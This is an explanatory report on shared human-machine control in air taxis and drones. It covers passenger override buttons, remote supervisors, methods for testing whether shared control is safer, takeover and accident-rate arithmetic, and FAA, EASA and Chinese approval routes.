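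But an air taxi flying at 120 kilometres per hour covers a kilometre in the 30 seconds that a passenger might wait for a supervisor to answer a call. The supervisor then has to find out what is happening, which takes longer for someone in charge of several aircraft, as the psychologist Stephen Rice pointed out in Inside Science's *Will Passengers Ever Fly on Pilotless Planes?* (2017). *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* adds that remote operators are expensive and that a natural disaster could bring many calls at once. A sudden storm over a city would also bring many calls to an air-taxi control room. The button should therefore immediately start both the diversion and the call, so that the passenger does not have to wait for permission but the supervisor can still cancel the landing.

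**Prompts from the machine** can make passengers notice a problem, but only one that the machine has detected, and in most of those cases the machine should act by itself. Prompts can also keep passengers from overriding when they should. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot when it explained its directions. A faulty aircraft that displays "Turning to avoid traffic" could reassure a passenger who was right to be worried.

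Prompts are more useful for finding out what the aircraft cannot sense. If a temperature sensor gives an odd reading, the screen could show the question "Does anyone smell smoke?" next to the landing button. An alarm alone may not be enough. According to Wagner, many people do nothing when a building alarm sounds because they assume it is false.

Leaving out the control prevents every kind of misuse, and in the calculation it does better than a joystick. But the aircraft then has to detect a cabin fire or a sick passenger with its own sensors, or rely on a supervisor to notice.

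| Remedy | Reasons for non-use it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Not knowing how; fear of making things worse | Passengers on short trips will accept very little of it |
| "Land now" button | Not knowing how; too little time | No help if the landing system has failed; easy to press needlessly |
| Call to a supervisor | Fear of making things worse; waiting for someone else | Slow, and many passengers may call at once |
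| Prompts | Seeing no danger | Can't reveal a fault that the machine has missed; may increase excessive trust |
| No control | None | Nobody on board can report what the sensors miss, unless there is a call link |

For an air taxi carrying strangers, the most reasonable combination is a guarded landing button that also calls the supervisor, plus a few seconds of practice before boarding. A joystick makes sense only for someone who has learned to use it and is therefore more like a pilot than a passenger.

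### The value of an override that nobody uses

An override might be worth having even if it never prevents an accident. AVSC argues that passengers should have some control in situations they perceive as emergencies, partly because this builds confidence in automated vehicles. In Berlin, riders connected the emergency button with feeling safe, and one thought it was good to have for anxious people.

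Consent is another argument for a button that ends the flight early. A passenger who changes their mind in a car can usually ask to get out, but in the air this button is the only way to withdraw the consent they gave when they boarded. It matters to them even if they never use it, much as a clearly marked exit matters in a theatre.

The objection to the button is that it may comfort passengers only because they overestimate what it can do. If it sends its request through the aircraft's computer, it cannot help when that computer fails, which is the failure passengers fear most. It will seldom help with other failures either if most passengers would freeze. People might then board an aircraft they would refuse if they understood how little the button could do. After a crash, the company could also point out that nobody pressed the button and shift some of the blame to passengers, who had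 no duty to fly the aircraft.

Whether the button offers honest comfort depends on what the company promises. A button labelled "Land at the nearest available pad" does so if it works as labelled, and the briefing can add that landing may take several minutes. The label "Emergency control" suggests a power that the passenger does not have. Until the company has evidence of what passengers do, its safety case should assume that they will fix nothing. It should still count the accidents that unneeded presses could cause, because those can happen even if the button never saves a flight.

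## Testing whether shared control is safer and getting it approved

A safety case can assume that passengers will not correct any errors, but a company that puts a pilot on board usually wants the safety case to count the pilot's contribution to safety. It may claim that the pilot and the machine will each correct some of the other's errors. Serious accidents are too rare for a few hundred test flights to prove this. Developers therefore collect evidence in stages. They analyse hazards on paper, simulate many flights, test people in a simulator, fly with a safety pilot and monitor the aircraft in service.

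### Hazard analysis of person and machine together

In a conventional safety assessment, analysts start with a failure and work out how the aircraft and crew would respond. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper presented in May 2025 by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, discusses how to assess eVTOLs in which people and machines divide the work in new ways. In a traditional cockpit, analysts can often predict the crew's response from long experience. They have no such experience with a new division of work, so their prediction is a guess until somebody tests it. After the 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two committees of the engineering body SAE to address the problem. The resulting guidance was still in draft when the NASA paper appeared.

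The analysis also has to find accidents in which every part works as designed. Hobbs and colleagues used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this. Researchers at MIT have extended STPA to several controllers that work together, in a method called STPA-Teaming. The analyst looks for dangerous combinations of commands as well as dangerous single commands. Another danger is a mismatch between responsibility and authority, as when a supervisor is responsible for an aircraft that only its computer can steer.

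The MIT researchers examined 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace systems. Shared or shifting authority and similar complications were more common in systems that had not yet entered service. The sample may not represent all of aerospace, but it suggests that designers have the least experience with the arrangements that most need analysis.

A hazard analysis does not give accident rates, and it covers only the situations included in the model. Researchers at Iowa State University, also working for NASA, warn that if the model leaves out a dangerous scenario, the design can pass a later computer check without being tested against that scenario.

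### Simulating thousands of flights

Simulation can estimate how often the hazards on the list lead to an accident. The software varies the wind, weight, map errors, sensor faults and pilot's reactions between runs, and counts the accidents. Most ordinary flights contain no danger, so starting every run in a dangerous situation saves time.

If the machine takes over in time in all of 10,000 simulated approaches to a hillside, its true rate of missed takeovers in such approaches is very probably below 3 in 10,000. If a real aircraft meets this danger once in 100,000 flight hours, the machine should miss fewer than 3 takeovers in a billion flight hours, a rate too low for any flight test to show directly.

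The figure is reliable only if the simulated approaches resemble real ones and the estimate of once in 100,000 hours is right. The pilot is the hardest part to simulate. If every simulated pilot recognises a false takeover within three seconds, the override will appear to work in simulation even if real pilots take longer or fail to recognise it.

Simulation can still show whether a supervisor has the time and information to do the job. In a study described by Neogi and colleagues, researchers at Pennsylvania State University simulated a day of 60 delivery flights by five electric drones. One drone had a degraded battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. The researchers varied who received which information and when they checked it, and no arrangement detected the problem perfectly. People and software missed or delayed checks when they had other work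 to do, and in real operations people usually don't notice a missed check if the flight goes well. A company that relies on supervisors should therefore schedule their checks and plan for those that come too late.

### Measures for a trial with people

A simulator trial replaces the modelled pilot with a real one, who can be confused, bored or overconfident. Researchers can stage situations that would be too dangerous to test in flight and repeat them exactly, but they cannot reproduce the fear of dying, and few simulators reproduce the forces of a hard recovery. The table lists the main measures.

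| Measure | How to record it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed takeovers | The share of staged dangers in which the machine should have acted and did not | The pilot may have escaped unaided, which hides the miss |
| Unneeded takeovers | The number per flight hour in which the pilot would have stayed safe | Somebody has to judge what the pilot would have done |
| Remaining margin | The smallest distance or time to the hazard on each run | An average hides the worst run |
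| Time to respond | From the first sign of trouble to the first correct action | The pilot's first movement may be the wrong one |
| Workload | A questionnaire, or performance on a second task | Less work is not always better |
| Awareness | Pause the simulator and ask for the height, the speed and who is flying | The question itself may prompt people to pay attention |
| Trust | Ratings, and how often people override the machine or switch it off | People's ratings may not match their actions |
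| Performance after handback | Errors in speed, height and path while the person flies unaided | The machine may hand back an aircraft that is hard to fly |

The remaining margin is useful because collisions are rare even in trials, but a single close approach is weak evidence. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) tested a legged robot and found that the smallest distance to the centre of an obstacle was 0.25 metres with shared control and 0.16 metres with a person alone, but the safety gain was not statistically significant. One careless run can set the minimum, so researchers should compare the margins from all the runs.

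People's sense of safety cannot replace physical measures such as collision rate. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), people steering a simulated robot felt much less safe with one kind of assistance, which they found too aggressive, than with direct control, although the collision rates were similar. Conversely, a smooth system could make people feel safe while the safety margin shrinks.

A trial should not count every reduction in workload as a benefit. Uzun and Yildiz found in simulation that even properly working assistance reduced the modelled pilot's workload so much that they considered it a risk to awareness.

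### Why a trial needs three conditions

A trial needs to test the person alone, the machine alone and the two together to show whether sharing control is better than either flying alone. If it compares only the person alone with shared control, it can show that the machine's help is useful, but not that sharing is better than letting the machine fly. Suppose beginners land safely on 40 percent of attempts alone and on 80 percent with shared control. If the machine alone succeeds on 60 percent, the combination is better than either. If the machine alone succeeds on 95 percent, the person is making the result worse.

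Two studies outside aviation tested manual, autonomous and shared control, with different results. In *SAPS* (2026), a real robot completed 8.3 percent of its tasks on its own, and people controlling it remotely completed 34.5 percent. Three ways of sharing control raised the completion rate to between 64 and 77 percent, so both the person and the machine were contributing. In the simulated tasks, one of the three did no better than the person alone. In *CoNav Chair* (2025), a wheelchair trial, shared and autonomous driving both did significantly better than manual driving on one measure, but did not differ from each other. Without the autonomous runs, the researchers might have credited the person's judgement with a gain that the machine could achieve alone.

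The three conditions should use the same aircraft, routes and displays, and different people should fly them in different orders. Expecting help might by itself change how people drive or rate their experience, so Oh and colleagues told all 83 drivers in their racing study that they might receive help from AI, including the control group, which received none.

Volunteers who have just heard a briefing on automatic takeovers are probably more attentive than most pilots will be in service. The trial should therefore include people who are busy with another task and people who have watched an uneventful flight for half an hour. If the company plans to let untrained people fly, the trial has to include them too, because test pilots' results are weak evidence of how untrained people will perform.

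Some takeovers in a trial should be faulty, since a trial in which the machine is always right rewards people for never overriding it. In *Spatio-Temporal Segmentation of Eye Movements During Complex Decision Making*, people supervised a simulated drone whose avoidance system had an error rate of 25 percent. Researchers get plenty of errors to study at that rate, but participants also come to expect them. In service, a pilot might meet one faulty takeover in a career. A more realistic trial would hide a single fault late in a long session. Each person can be surprised only once, so the trial would need many people. For comparison, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, which used simulated air traffic control, had 204 participants, 102 at each of two degrees of automation.

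### Recent trials of assisted drone flying

The newest drone trial, reported in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), measured how well people flew on their own after training with an automatic coach. In a drone-racing simulator, 33 people were randomly assigned to one of three kinds of coach. Everyone flew two laps without the coach, up to 15 laps with it (about 40 minutes), and two more without it.

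One coach estimated the learner's skill and varied its help, sometimes helping less so that the learner could make mistakes. Another reduced its help on a fixed schedule. The third was a copilot that changed the learner's commands as little as possible, like the safety filters that protect a pilot near an obstacle. The table shows how the learners' flying changed from the laps before coaching to the laps after it.

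| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the learner | −27.9% | −3.52 |
| Fades on a fixed schedule | −11.3% (not significant) | −2.00 |
| Changes commands as little as possible | −6.2% (not significant) | −1.11 (not significant) |

The minimal-change copilot produced no reliable improvement in unaided flying. A student who trains with such a copilot might pass a test with it on and fly poorly once it is off. However, with only 11 people per group, the differences between the coaches were not statistically significant. No group practised without a coach, so it is unclear from the trial whether people learned less with the copilot than they would have alone. The learners also controlled only roll and yaw, while software handled thrust and pitch.

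Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, found a similar sign of dependence with a simpler vehicle. They asked 66 people to steer a simulated robot through a flat maze, once alone and once with a minimal-change filter. Half used the filter first. With the filter, people had no collisions, finished faster, reported less workload and felt more in control. But those who used the filter first were slower when steering alone than those who started without it, despite the extra practice.

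One participant reported choosing a shorter and more aggressive route with the filter on. This is harmless while the filter works, but if it fails or meets a hazard it was not designed for, the pilot may already be flying with less margin than they would have left without it. Researchers can test for this by switching the filter off without warning and measuring the margin that remains.

The strongest results with a real drone come from an older study, *From Novice to Skilled* (Backman et al., 2023), in which 29 people landed a drone on small platforms about 11 metres away and inspected others by photographing them from above. The software averaged its own speed command with the pilot's. With this help, people succeeded at each task about 96 percent of the time. Ten of them returned the following week to fly without help. Only 10 of their 60 landing attempts succeeded, and five of them never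 landed successfully. They completed 54 percent of the inspections according to the results table, though the text once gives 56 percent.

The unassisted flights always came last, so practice should have favoured them, and flight order probably does not explain the gap. But the ten who returned were not a random sample, and the drone never flew the tasks alone. The software could infer which of nine identical platforms the pilot wanted only from the pilot's stick movements. A fair test of full automation would let the person choose a platform on a screen and leave the flying to the drone. If that also succeeded 96 percent of the time, the pilot's steering in the assisted flights would have contributed only the choice of platform.

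Air-Guardian's trial also did not test the machine alone, and in the FAA's 2026 simulator study the pilots and the beginners used different controls. These trials are good evidence that assistance helps inexperienced people complete a task, but they provide almost no evidence about whether shared control would prevent more accidents than full automation.

### Flight tests with a safety pilot

A real flight exposes the software to gusts, vibration, noisy sensors and delays that the simulation may have simplified. On the F-16 with Guardrails, Singletary and colleagues also adjusted the backup turn based on pilots' comments about how it felt. A simulation without people could not have provided those comments.

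The safety pilot makes such tests acceptable but is a poor model of the pilot in service. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests of a two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. During takeoff, the safety pilot held a hand over the switch that disengaged the automation. This was the right precaution, but a pilot whose hand is already at the switch overrides faster than one who is looking at a map, so a company that measures override times this way will overestimate how much protection the override gives.

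The test pilots also accepted larger and faster control movements when they made the movements themselves, although they knew that the automation had finer control. Pilots may therefore override a necessary recovery because it feels violent. The same review is better evidence of what the pilots did than of how their trust in the aircraft changed during a flight, because only five crew members took part and they rated their trust afterwards from videos and flight data.

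When a safety pilot intervenes, nobody sees what the machine would have done next. Engineers can estimate this by starting a simulation from the recorded moment of the override and leaving the machine in control. If the simulation is accurate, the pilot probably prevented an accident if the simulated aircraft crashes, and the override was probably unneeded if it recovers.

### How many takeovers are needed

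Once the aircraft is in service, its operator can count takeovers, but a large number of them may come from a detector that looks excellent on paper. Suppose a danger arises once in 100,000 flight hours and the machine detects 99 percent of dangers. It also triggers falsely once in 10,000 hours. In a million flight hours there are 10 dangers, and the machine takes over in 9.9 of them on average. It also takes over 100 times when nothing is wrong. The share of takeovers that are needed is

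9.9 / (9.9 + 100) = 0.09

The machine detects 99 percent of dangers, but only about 9 percent of its takeovers are needed, because safe hours are much more common than dangerous moments. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Needed takeovers per million hours | Unneeded takeovers per million hours | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Detection rises to 99.9% | 9.99 | 100 | 9% |
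| False triggers fall to one in 100,000 hours | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Danger arises once in 10,000 hours | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Better detection barely changes the share, while fewer false triggers change it greatly. The last row could represent less skilled pilots, who get into danger more often. The same machine's triggers would be correct much more often with them than with experts, so a company cannot apply a result from one group to the other.

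An automatic takeover system can be worth having even if most of its takeovers are unneeded. If each detected danger would have ended in a crash, the system prevents 9.9 crashes in a million hours. It causes more crashes than it prevents only if more than about one in ten of its unneeded takeovers ends in a crash. Unneeded takeovers are too rare to annoy pilots much, because a private pilot who flies 100 hours a year would experience one about once in a century. But this also means that pilots get no practice at recognising them.

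To use these figures, the operator has to classify every takeover after the flight, using the sensor data and a simulation of what would have happened without the takeover. The machine leaves no record of dangers it did not detect, so the operator has to count missed takeovers separately. This can be done by searching the flight data for close approaches to terrain or traffic in which no takeover occurred.

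### How many flights without an accident are enough

Companies often cite the number of flights they have made without an accident. If the true chance of an accident on each flight is *p*, the chance of *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this to 5 percent:

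e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3

After *n* flights without an accident, the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate is therefore about 3/*n*. For EHang's 3,000 flights, that is one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million flights, or just over four years for a hundred aircraft that each made 20 flights a day. One accident along the way would raise the total to about 4.7 million flights.

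The exact formula is better for small numbers of trials. Guardrails kept the F-16 within its altitude and boundary limits at all 14 test points. Even if these count as independent trials, the formula shows that the failure rate could still be as high as 19 percent.

The calculation assumes that all the flights are alike. Three million sightseeing flights in good weather would not show what happens on a gusty night between buildings. A major software update also makes the earlier flights weaker evidence, because they tested the old software.

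Comparing two arrangements takes even longer than testing one. Suppose that aircraft without a guard have one accident in 100,000 hours and that adding a guard halves the rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 4.5 million flying hours with the guard and the same number without it, during which about 68 accidents would occur. Nobody would plan such an experiment, so operators have to learn from more frequent events, such as near misses, overrides and unstable flying after a handback. These are useful warnings, but the ratio of near misses to accidents may change once the guard prevents some accidents.

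Neogi and colleagues recommend that new arrangements enter service in stages, starting with work such as fighting wildfires or hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risk would also have much to gain. The operator should plan from the start to collect data that could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

### The FAA's four categories

Since flights alone cannot prove that an aircraft is safe enough, regulators also judge its design, including how far it may rely on a human. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation*, published in September 2025, classifies automated tasks instead of whole aircraft. For example, an aircraft may hold its height without supervision while the pilot still has to look out for traffic.

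| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, in some conditions | No, while it is operating | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

The framework contains no accident rates or reliability figures. The FAA presents it as a first step whose principles later requirements can build on. Its categories still indicate how much a design could rely on a human to handle faults. For a supervised task, the design may rely on the pilot to notice a fault and respond, if the manufacturer shows that a qualified pilot can. For an alternative task, the pilot can fly but need not be watching, so it would be unreasonable to rely on the pilot to notice a fault without an alert. For an autonomous task, the design cannot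 rely on a human at all, because nobody can intervene.

An automatic takeover to avoid terrain fits the alternative category best if the pilot can override it. If the pilot is locked out during the recovery, the task is autonomous for those seconds, and the machine must respond correctly in every condition it could meet. A passenger's "land now" button doesn't change the category of the landing, because the passenger still cannot land the aircraft.

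The FAA acknowledges that traditional methods of assessing failures do not consider the range of pilots' behaviour. It also has no method yet for deciding which knowledge and skills pilots no longer need. Manufacturers are responsible for designing for how pilots can be expected to perform and behave, so they cannot rely on an ideal pilot. The FAA also advises against words such as "assistant" and "teaming", which NASA's researchers use throughout their paper, because a pilot who thinks of the automation as a person may misjudge what it can do.

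### When a pilot's intervention should count

Neogi and colleagues give the clearest test of when a safety assessment can count the pilot as protection, though they do not set rules. The pilot must have enough time to respond, enough awareness to know what is wrong, and enough skill left to correct it. If any of these is missing, they think the assessment may not be able to count the pilot.

A company can test such a claim with the same arithmetic it uses for accidents. To show that at least 99 percent of pilots would override a faulty takeover in time, it would need to test about 300 representative pilots and have all of them succeed. Most simulator trials are far too small to support that claim.

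The researchers still expect eVTOLs to depend on people to handle unforeseen dangers. They cite a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 percent of these incidents, and in over 45 percent of those cases the crew had no checklist for the malfunction. This is good evidence that pilots improvise successfully, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the review covered only successes.

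### Europe's requirements

EASA published a special condition for small aircraft that take off and land vertically in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Air taxis that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas must meet its stricter "enhanced" category. These aircraft must be able to continue to a safe landing after a failure. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and each combination of failures that could cause one must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating such a low rate through flight tests would take about three billion hours, so manufacturers have to rely on analysis, component tests and independent backups.

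European guidance for airliners allows credit for a crew's response under conditions similar to NASA's. The crew must have the necessary information and be able to act in time, without neglecting other safety tasks or needing exceptional skill or strength. An air-taxi manufacturer can make the same kind of argument for a trained pilot on board, but not for an untrained passenger.

The European operating rules for air taxis adopted in 2024 cover aircraft with a pilot on board. Carrying people without an onboard pilot falls under the "certified" category of drone operations, which requires a certified aircraft, an approved operator and a licence for any remote pilot. A company that removes the onboard pilot therefore needs a different route to approval, and it can no longer claim credit for that pilot's response in its safety assessment.

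### How China approved the EH216-S

China's aviation authority had no standard category for an aircraft that carries passengers without a pilot, so in February 2022 it issued special conditions for EHang's model alone. These covered the whole system that keeps a flight safe: the aircraft, the ground control station and the radio link. The authority certified the design in October 2023 and EHang's production in April 2024.

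After certifying the aircraft, the authority still had to approve the companies that would operate it before commercial passenger flights could begin. It granted the first two operating certificates in March 2025. These operators started with flights from single sites, an approach that lets a regulator approve an aircraft before anyone has shown that it can handle every situation a pilot could.

This approval could not give passengers any safety credit, because they have no flight controls. Regulators seldom publish a manufacturer's safety assessment, and outsiders cannot tell how much credit the Chinese authority gave the ground crew. The amount of credit will matter more if EHang assigns several aircraft to each supervisor, because any credit based on one person watching one flight would no longer apply.
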